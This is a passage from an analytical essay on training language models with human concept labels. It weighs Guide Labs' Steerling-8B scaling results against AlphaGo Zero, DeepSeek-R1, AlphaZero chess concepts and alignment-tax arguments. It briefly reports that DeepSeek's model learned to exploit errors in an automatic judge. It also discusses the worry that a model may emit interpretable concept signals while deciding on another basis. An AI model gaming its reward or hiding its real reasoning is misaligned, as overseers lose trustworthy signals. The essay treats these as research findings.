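The discovered concepts hint at what Atlas's library lacks. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists British spellings, typing errors, broken characters and the word "you" in six languages. These mostly describe how a text is written, whereas the library mostly describes its subject, and a model needs both to predict the next word.

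When Guide Labs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the residual, leaving only its 135,000 named and discovered concepts, its language-modelling loss was clearly worse throughout than with the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the improvement over guessing.

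Some of that loss may come from compression rather than from missing concepts. To save parameters, Guide Labs confined the vectors of all discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, while this model's hidden state has 2,304. The result still resembles those for image models, which lost accuracy with strict bottlenecks and regained it with side channels.

### The matched comparison

An earlier study, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), compared models of three sizes with and without a concept layer. Benchmark scores for the two kinds of model rose almost together during training, and the study describes interpretability as a fixed tax.

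The June report makes a more systematic comparison of four families of models: diffusion models and autoregressive models (which write one token after another), each with and without the concept layer. All the models trained on the same collection of text with the same optimiser and type of learning-rate schedule. For each compute budget, Guide Labs trained four to six model sizes and fitted a curve to find the lowest achievable loss. It then fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−α) for compute C. It used a separate formula to estimate the loss floor, the loss a family would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

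| Family | Exponent α | Loss floor | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, plain | 0.060 | 1.857 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Autoregressive, with concepts | 0.070 | 1.193 | 0.61 to 1.36 |
| Diffusion, plain | 0.053 | 2.658 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 1.942 | 1.00 to 2.10 |

Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer adds a small, fixed offset to the loss rather than a penalty that grows with scale. It describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists span a factor of about 17 for the plain models (6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations) and about 31 for the concept models (10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰). Steerling-8B used far more compute, 7.6 × 10²² operations, but Guide Labs did not train a plain version of it for comparison.

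There is only weak evidence that concept labels speed up learning at large scale. The concept families in the table have larger exponents and lower floors than the plain models. At face value, this means their losses should eventually drop below those of the plain models, rather than differ by a fixed offset.

The floors are extrapolated from a narrow range of budgets to an infinite one, and their intervals are wide. The intervals for the autoregressive pair don't overlap, but they account only for the results' scatter around the fitted curve, not for the possibility that something else is affecting the curve's shape.

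Guide Labs identifies one such cause. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This raises the losses of the smallest concept models, and the effect shrinks as models grow, which makes the curve steeper.

This effect could be large enough to account for the higher exponent that Guide Labs measured. Suppose the concept layer only raised the loss, by 10% at the smallest budget and by 5% at the largest. The fitted exponent for the autoregressive family would then rise from 0.060 to about 0.074, which is more than the measured 0.070. The concept models would still have a higher loss than the plain ones at every budget.

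Steerling-8B also tests the extrapolation. The power law for diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.25 at Steerling's budget, but the actual loss was 2.72. A formula that included the floor predicted 2.61, which is still too low. If the handicap had made the curve too steep, we would expect both predictions to be too low, but Steerling's different training data and masking schedule may have contributed to the errors.

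### Converting a loss gap into compute

A small gap in loss can mean a large gap in compute, just as a small gap in error meant a large gap in the number of images for the knee X-rays. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), a model whose loss is r times another's needs r^(1/α) times as much compute to match it. With α = 0.06, a loss 1% higher takes 1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18 times the compute, or 18% more. A 5% gap takes about 2.3 times the compute, and a 10% gap about 4.9 times.

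Guide Labs doesn't list the losses for each compute budget, but its published numbers allow a rough estimate. The power law for diffusion models with concepts gives a loss of 2.25 at Steerling's budget. At 10²⁰ operations, which is 760 times less compute, it gives 2.25 × 760^0.072, or about 3.63. Judging by the scale of the published charts, the best plain diffusion model at that budget had a loss between 3.25 and 3.45. The concept model's loss was therefore about 5% to 12% higher. With its exponent of 0.072, it would need two to five times the compute to match the plain model's loss.

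The charts for autoregressive models suggest the same conclusion. The best plain model seems to have reached a loss between 2.45 and 2.65 with 10²⁰ operations. The best concept model used three times as much compute but seems to have reached a higher loss, between 2.65 and 2.85.

These estimates apply to small models, and part of the gap should shrink with scale. By Guide Labs' formula, the concept layer adds about 20% to the computation per token for a model with 400 million parameters, but less than 4% for Steerling-8B. Any slowdown from training the network on two objectives at once might not shrink in the same way. Training a plain version of Steerling-8B would test this directly. Pretraining the original took 320 graphics processors about 21 days.

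Guide Labs' compute figures also leave out annotation. Running a model over text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so labelling 1.24 trillion tokens with the 600-million-parameter annotator takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of Steerling's training compute. Tagging the original sample with Mistral-Small might add another 1% or 2%.

Leaving annotation compute out of the comparison matters more for the small models. Annotation would add nearly 30% to the compute per token for a model with 400 million parameters if the labels were used only for that model, but developers can reuse the same labels for many models.

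### What the comparison says about the labels

Unlike the plain models, the concept models have labels, a new layer, extra losses and random dropout of the residual during training. The labels could have helped the models learn while the rest of the design cancelled out the benefit. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train the same layer on shuffled labels or with the concept loss switched off. Guide Labs reports seven ablations, each testing one design choice, but none of them does either. The comparison is good evidence that the design as a whole didn't speed up learning at these scales, but weaker evidence about the labels themselves.

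There is good reason to expect topic labels to add little, because they summarise text that the model trains on anyway, and predicting that text already requires it to recognise the topic. A knee X-ray has only one grade, so labelling ten findings adds a lot of training signal. A chunk of text in Steerling's pretraining data averages about 110 tokens, each a possible prediction target, whereas Atlas's annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its evaluation. The labels do still count as privileged information, because the annotator reads the whole chunk while the model has to predict parts it can't see.

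### The benchmark claim

Guide Labs' headline claim makes Steerling-8B look better than its matched comparison does. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average scores on the seven benchmarks in the comparison, with and without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | All seven benchmarks | Without GSM8K |
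|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. It is ten points behind LLaDA, another diffusion model, which used about twice the compute.

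The GSM8K score comes from the choice of data. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% at the end of pretraining, which Guide Labs attributes to a shortage of mathematics in the training text. In a trial, training on another 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text raised the score to 44.1%. Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose from 29.8% to 46.4% during mid-training, which used better data and dropped a masking schedule that had hidden too much of the text.

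The model had concept labels all along, so changes of this size show how much benchmark scores depend on factors other than the labels. The peers differ from Steerling-8B in data, training methods and often architecture, so the table can't show whether labels saved compute. It does show that a model pretrained with tens of thousands of concepts can be reasonably capable.

### Other concept-supervised language models

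Other projects have trained language models with concepts on a smaller scale. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2025), which Guide Labs lists among its team's earlier work, describes a model that learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The June report also describes work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who used ChatGPT to define concepts for classifying reviews and news stories. The news concepts were categories such as sport, business and technology.

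Such narrow libraries can't supervise a general language model, but concept labels might be more likely to speed up learning in specialised models. A laboratory measurement of a protein, for example, can contain information that is hard to work out from its sequence, whereas Atlas's topic labels come entirely from the text.

### Whether the model uses its named concepts

A common objection to training on interpretability signals is that a model can learn to produce the right signals without using them to reach its answers. The concept loss rewards Steerling-8B for recognising that a passage is about fire or sales, but the model could do this and still choose its words on some other basis. If so, its concepts would be a poor guide to its behaviour, and low training costs would matter much less.

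Guide Labs replies that the concepts lie on the path to the output. The output layer is linear, so the score for any token y is exactly

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token. If the named concepts contribute 3, the discovered concepts 4 and the residual 1, the score is 8. Removing the named concepts at this point lowers it to exactly 5.

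This would still be true if the concepts had the wrong names. The residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over, so outside training the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state into random vectors and a remainder, and the scores would decompose just as exactly. Guide Labs accepts that an accurate account of a concept's effect doesn't guarantee an accurate name. It gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, a form of leakage. The decomposition also explains only the last step, not the 32 layers of calculation before it.

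A better reply depends on how much the concepts contribute in practice. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from concepts, and that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The share was about 88% after mid-training. But these figures combine the named concepts with the discovered ones, which had no human labels during training.

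The calculation also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered concepts subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' reported share is 95%, even though their net contribution is 1, the same as the residual's.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the concepts' share rose with more compute, although larger models might be expected to find more ways around the concept layer. Models trained with more compute also detected the labelled concepts more accurately. Larger models separated named from discovered concepts better, and models trained on more text had concept vectors that better matched their names. These results are encouraging, but the training losses directly reward detection and separation, so improvement in those two abilities doesn't answer the objection.

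Interventions are a more direct test, because changing a concept should change the text in the way the concept's name suggests. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) added the vector for each of 100 concepts to the model's internal state while the model continued 20 prompts per concept. An AI judge's average score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and text quality fell by 16%.

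The technical report's results are less favourable. Adding a concept's vector to the model after pretraining raised the concept's score from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, but naming and describing the concept in the prompt reached 0.91 with much better text quality. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The researchers added the vectors in earlier layers, so this suggests that those layers didn't represent these concepts in the same form as the concept layer. It doesn't contradict the exact decomposition at the end of the model.

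Guide Labs says this happened because the model had never encountered such additions in training. So during mid-training, the company rewarded the model for activating an added concept and for choosing words associated with it. The concept score rose to 1.25 and text quality improved. This made the model easier to control, but success on a test the model has trained for is weaker evidence of how it normally works.

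Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that changing concept activations cut the rate of harmful responses from 80% to 29% on a set of dangerous prompts. One of its methods copied the whole pattern of activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the harmful prompt. This can produce a refusal even if the individual concepts don't match their names. A more informative test would remove one named concept at a time from ordinary text and check whether only related words became less likely. Repeating the test on a model trained with shuffled labels would show how much of the effect depends on correct labels.

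## Comparisons of learning with and without human concepts

If human concepts help a model early and hold it back later, only a long training run will show both effects. Most experiments with concept labels are too small to show this. Game-playing programs and reasoning models allow longer comparisons, because developers have trained very strong versions both with and without human examples. But those examples are moves and worked solutions, which only partly resemble concept labels.

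### Go with and without human games

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a leading player of the board game Go. Its neural networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

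AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selects and the game's winner. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the training targets keep improving.

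For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in recorded amateur games. The player built on this network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

| Test on professional games | Human-trained, 3 days | Self-play, 3 days | Larger self-play network, 40 days |
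|---|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, even though it played worse. A network that learns to copy people also copies their mistakes. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, but its error is larger in their table.

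"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" concludes that learning without human data takes only a few hours longer than learning with it and reaches a much higher level. But hours are a poor measure of computation here, because many machines played at the same time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine would need about 12 years to play that many. The human-trained network used games that people had already played, so human data saved a great deal of computation early on.

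The comparison also makes human knowledge seem more limiting to the final result than it was. The human-trained network learned from a fixed collection of games and was never then trained through self-play, so it had no better examples to learn from.

AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm, search method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero. However, it was first trained on human games and received board features designed by people. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 4,858, compared with 5,185 for the AlphaGo Zero network that trained for 40 days. A gap of 327 points means the stronger player should win about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games.

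Even this gap may not come from human knowledge. Silver and colleagues don't report how long Master trained, and it differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways, such as playing out quick simulated games to help evaluate positions. In a separate experiment, changing the type of network raised the rating by over 600 points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. Each of these gains was larger than the gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero.

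Human moves also differ from concept labels. A Go player's move is an answer for the network to copy, whereas a concept label might identify a group of stones that the opponent can't capture. A network could learn to recognise such groups and still choose better moves than any person. A network that only copies moves is limited by the quality of human play, while ontology bias comes from missing or badly drawn categories. Master's human-designed board features are closer to concept labels, but the program received them during both training and play, so they weren't privileged information.

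AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the concepts people use in Go without being given labels for them. Silver and colleagues report that it learned standard corner sequences, the life and death of groups, and the value of keeping the initiative. It later favored corner sequences that people had not known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A few labels for ladders might have saved training time, although nobody tested this.

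### Reasoning models with and without worked solutions

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran a similar comparison with language models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that human reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. They argue that people's written solutions often leave out useful steps, such as checking and reconsidering, so a model that copies these solutions may not learn those steps.

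To test this idea, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained language model, without first training it on worked examples. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming, science or logic. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format but did not judge the reasoning. Training then made the higher-scoring attempts in each group more likely.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers became longer, and words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. No one gave it examples of this behaviour during this stage of training.

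R1-Zero still began with a great deal of human knowledge, because its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including large amounts of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some web pages included answers from OpenAI's models. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero therefore learned to select and extend patterns already in its training data. It also had to write its reasoning as text, so it kept using words people had invented.

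Despite their hypothesis, Guo and colleagues used worked examples when they trained the final model, R1. Their main reason was the product: R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. They collected thousands of examples in four steps:

1. R1-Zero made several attempts at each problem.
2. The researchers kept readable attempts with correct answers.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same way.
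4. People checked the results.

The examples were therefore human mainly in style. Most of the problem-solving came from R1-Zero.

The table gives scores at several stages. AIME and CNMO are mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond is a test of advanced science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after worked examples | After reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
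|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The researchers trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples before any reinforcement learning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 59.0%. This is strong evidence that worked solutions can help early. R1-Zero scored higher, at 77.9%, but the researchers did not add the examples to R1-Zero, so the difference does not show that the examples lowered the score.

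This early gain took a lot of computation overall because the examples depended on R1-Zero, which took 101,000 GPU hours to train. Preparing the worked examples and other training data took another 5,000 GPU hours, and training R1 took 41,000. A developer without a model like R1-Zero would have to get the solutions from people or another model.

The later results partly support the idea that human-style reasoning is limiting. After reinforcement learning, the model with worked examples still scored lower than R1-Zero on both mathematics competitions and on science. The final R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and much higher on programming, but nine points lower on CNMO and four points lower on GPQA Diamond.

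Several other differences could explain these scores. R1 trained for about 80 hours and R1-Zero for 198 on the same hardware, and later stages of R1's training added hundreds of thousands of other examples. R1 also received a reward for reasoning in a single language. In a separate test on a model with seven billion parameters, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. To isolate the effect of the worked examples, researchers would need to give both models the same rewards and amount of reinforcement learning.

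Smaller models benefited more from worked solutions. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using only reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The same kind of model scored 72.6% after imitating about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. R1 is much larger, so this gain includes knowledge that the smaller model might never have found by itself. The result also shows that the source of a worked solution matters, because a model that copies a stronger model isn't necessarily limited to human ability.

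Worked solutions resemble concept labels more than Go moves do, because they describe the steps between the question and the answer. But they don't come from a fixed list of concepts, and a model can write a human-style explanation while internally computing the answer in a different way. R1's examples mostly changed how the model expressed its reasoning, so they are a weak test of whether human concepts limit learning.

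DeepSeek also tried process supervision, which is closer to concept labels because it scores each step. Guo and colleagues report that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that the model learned to exploit errors in an automatic judge. They found that the benefits didn't justify the extra computation in their large-scale training. These problems are less serious for knee X-rays, where radiologists have already agreed on a short list of findings.

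### Concepts that chess players had not learned

Human categories can limit a model only if useful concepts exist outside them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by self-play. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal values. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero selected with weaker lines it had searched but not selected.

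In a simplified version of the method, z⁺ is the network's internal state at some point in the chosen line, and z⁻ is its state at the same point in a rejected line. The method finds a concept vector v by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every point compared.

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours concepts that involve few of the network's internal values. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero seemed to avoid, such as losing a piece.

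They then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested whether each concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

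The teaching test is evidence that non-human concepts can speed learning too. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the student matched the final AlphaZero's moves as often as an AlphaZero version with between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of self-play training. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, even though AlphaZero had also supplied the best moves for those positions, so the advantage came partly from grouping positions by concept. But the researchers kept only concepts that taught the student well, so an average concept would help less.

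Schut and colleagues next tested whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts. Each player first solved 12 or 16 puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved the same number of new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
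| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles. The results suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much the training helped.

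Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often used familiar chess ideas but gave them different priorities. One concept, related to the idea of space, involved improving the positions of the player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which later allowed a queen sacrifice. In another, it advanced a pawn from in front of its own king, which players normally avoid.

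This means that even a long list of human concepts used for supervision could leave out useful combinations. A bottleneck could recover some of them if its final stage were flexible enough to combine concepts in new ways. The grandmasters' improvement also suggests that the set of human concepts can grow. Researchers could find a useful concept in a model trained without labels, teach people to recognise it and add it to the concept set of a later model. The chess study tested the first two steps but not the third.

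### Agreement with human judgments across many models

Researchers can also study human concepts by measuring how closely a model's representations resemble people's. For example, they can ask people which images look alike and check whether a vision model gives those images similar representations. A model can score highly on such a test without being trained on any concept labels.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared models' agreement with human representations to their ability to learn a new task from only a few examples. Among 491 vision models, those with high or low agreement tended to learn better than those in between, a U-shaped relationship. Models with high agreement also performed better on unusual natural images and when the type of image changed.

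Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U-shape using information theory. A simplified example shows how such a curve can arise. Suppose people and a model each decide which of two images is more like a third. If they agree 90% of the time, the model's answers remove about 53% of the uncertainty about the human answers. If they agree only 10% of the time, the model's answers are just as informative, because an observer can reverse them. If they agree half the time, the model's answers provide no information about the human answers.

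The U-shape fits the idea that human concepts help when data is scarce, but it also shows that models can learn quickly without them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The U-shape also complicates the case for partial concept supervision because, if the relationship were causal, making a very unusual model slightly more human-like could reduce its ability to learn from a few examples.

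However, a correlation across models can't show that agreement with people causes faster learning, because models also differ in size, design and training data. A model trained on more images might both agree with people more often and learn new categories faster. Many vision models share designs or data, so the 491 models provide fewer than 491 independent comparisons. Few-shot tests usually use categories that people defined, which favours models that already group images as people do. A test based on categories with no human names would be fairer to models that group them differently.

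A better way to identify a cause is to change how closely a model matches human judgments and then measure the effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using a form of distillation. They trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments, then adjusted pretrained vision models to organise images as the teacher does. The adjusted models matched human judgments more closely and performed better on various other tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of images.

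This is stronger evidence that human judgments can improve a model, but similarity judgments give the model more freedom than concept labels do. They indicate that two images belong together without specifying why, and the model doesn't have to derive its answer from a list of named properties. The models had also been pretrained on large image collections, so the experiment supports adding human structure to a capable model but is weaker evidence about whether human concepts would have helped it learn from scratch.

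### Whether networks learn readable concepts without labels

If ordinary training already led networks to human-readable concepts, concept labels would add little speed, since the network would soon find the concepts anyway, and little bias, since it would have used similar categories without them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes the most direct recent case for the premise that ordinary networks are readable.

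Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Individual neurons, the basic units of a network, often seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The essay challenges a common explanation for this, the superposition hypothesis that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

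Cammarata argues that much of the apparent disorder had other causes. In InceptionV1, an older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broad concepts, such as cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

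The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, with each neuron's positive and negative activity counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

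Following a neuron through training can show why it responds to things that look unrelated. One neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might conclude that the neuron combined two arbitrary functions.

These percentages depend on human judgment. Cammarata notes that the results change with how weak activity is treated and what counts as a single function, and that the closer checks used relatively small samples. Features can also look meaningful in a network with random weights, because its inputs already have structure. Rating a random network's neurons the same way would help show how much of the 90% comes from learning.

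Other work at Goodfire suggests that single neurons don't fully explain how a model represents concepts. In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, describes a vision model that represents a rabbit with several dimensions, including separate places for its ears and face. He expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a network. Many neurons may still be readable, but a human concept may not correspond to any one of them.

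InceptionV1 learned from photographs that people had sorted into categories, and language models learn from human writing, so Cammarata's percentages, even if right, don't show that networks learn without human concepts. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it was given only the rules, the shape of the board and its symmetries. It learned many familiar Go concepts, but it learned ladders late. AlphaZero also learned concepts that chess experts lacked. Ordinary training can therefore produce many human concepts, though it may learn them in a different order and go on to learn others that people don't have.

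A readable network may also fail to learn the concepts a developer wants. In the end-to-end bird classifier that relied on backgrounds, a neuron for "forest path" would be easy to interpret but would still lead to mistakes. In the knee experiment by Koh and colleagues, linear probes on the end-to-end network recovered the findings less accurately than the bottlenecks predicted them, which is also evidence against the idea that labels are redundant.

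But the knee dataset was small, and large vision and language models learn from far more data. Both sets of results could therefore be right, as the crossover calculation suggests. If a network has enough data to learn most of the same features without labels, adding labels would mainly help developers find those features.

Researchers could measure how much training time concept labels save by training identical networks with and without them and checking at regular intervals how well each represents the concepts. Inspecting only the finished networks wouldn't be enough, because the features may have appeared early or late in training. If the unlabelled network caught up within a few thousand steps, the labels would have saved little time. The researchers would also need to look for useful features that only the unlabelled network had learned, since a test limited to the labelled concepts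 would miss ontology bias.

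## Consequences for the cost of safety and for developers' incentives

Whether developers adopt concept supervision will depend largely on its alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, includes developers' time in this tax, along with compute, money and lost performance. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If there is a tax, the entry gives two approaches, which it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. One is to find companies and governments willing to pay the tax, and the other is to reduce it.

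*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the drawbacks of aligning a model into lost performance, added development expense and delayed release. A developer may accept one of these drawbacks to gain elsewhere. Leike guesses that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, added 5% to 20% to the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. But people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the extra work produced a better product at less than a hundredth of the size.

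Concept supervision could involve a similar trade-off. It adds annotation costs and may raise or lower the compute a model needs to reach a given performance.

### Three cases and what they predict

| Case | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model | Likely voluntary adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tax | Less | Most developers, including those with no interest in safety |
| Fixed tax | More, by the same percentage at every size | Developers with a comfortable lead, or with customers who value readable concepts |
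| Growing tax | More, by a percentage that rises with size | Developers of small or specialised models |

If concept labels saved a lot of compute in large models, competition alone would lead developers to adopt them. There is no public sign that frontier developers pretrain on concept labels, which is weak evidence against a large negative tax. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post from Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, points out that companies choose among the approaches they know about. Start-ups rarely look more than a few months ahead, and a company that finds a profitable safety method has a reason to keep it secret.

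The same method can fall under different cases at different scales. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability, so a one-time solution and a permanent burden are two shapes of the same curve. For concept labels, the curve seems to start below zero, since they reduced the number of images needed in the knee X-ray task, and to rise above zero in language-model pretraining, where Guide Labs found a penalty that it considers fixed. A strict bottleneck has the worst curve, because extra compute can't remove its ontology bias.

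Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a way to tell a temporary tax from a permanent one. Young represents safety and each capability as directions in a model's internal state. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the capabilities. Under simplifying assumptions,

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d,

where d is the number of dimensions in the internal state. The first term, τ₀, is overlap that comes from the structure of the data. The second comes from m′ unrelated capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model has limited room. With 100 such capabilities, it falls from 10% at 1,000 dimensions to 1% at 10,000, while τ₀ stays the same. A developer could therefore plot the tax on each task against model size and see whether it keeps falling or levels off.

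The formula does not distinguish a capability that improves along with safety from one that gets worse, because it squares the overlap and so gives both the same tax rate. Young's separate condition for a negative tax does distinguish them, since it requires a change that improves capabilities to also move the model towards safety. The theory also describes small adjustments to a trained model, whereas concept labels shape a model from the start, so it provides a useful test but no prediction for concept supervision.

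### When annotation pays for itself

Suppose that an example with its answer costs c, its concept labels cost a, and ordinary training needs n examples. If labels cut the number needed to a fraction r, they save money when

rn(c + a) < nc, which means a < (1/r − 1)c.

For the knee X-rays, r was about 0.25 when counting images, so the labels for each example must cost less than three times as much as the example itself. At r = 0.8, they must cost less than a quarter as much. The limit also depends on whether r counts images or patients, since a quarter of the images may have included nearly as many patients as the full set. If recruiting patients is the main expense and labels reduce the number needed only to 90%, the labels for each patient must cost less than a ninth as much as recruiting one.

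Labelling an example can cost more and still save money overall if only some of the examples need labels. If a fraction f need them, the limit on the cost of labelling one example rises to (1/r − 1)c/f. In the ImageNet experiment by Lambert and colleagues, bounding boxes for 4% of the images gave nearly the full benefit. If concept labels worked as well with 4% of examples labelled, and r were still 0.25, labelling an example could cost up to 75 times as much as collecting it.

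Automatic annotation replaces a high price per label with a large initial expense and a low running cost. For instance, if a radiologist charges $60 to score the findings on an image, and an annotator that costs $60,000 to build does it for $1, the annotator becomes cheaper after about 1,000 images. An annotator has to learn the concepts it labels, so the saving is largest when a general-purpose model already recognizes them or when the developer can reuse the annotator for many models.

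In language-model pretraining, annotation takes little compute compared with the training itself. It added perhaps 3% or 4% to the compute for Steerling-8B, and the concept layer added less than 4%. The labels would have offset both if they had let the model reach the same performance with about 8% less text. Guide Labs found no such saving in its matched comparison. When a model needs more training with labels than without them, r is greater than 1 and the limit on a is negative, so using the labels loses money even if they are free.

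### Whether automatic labels are still human

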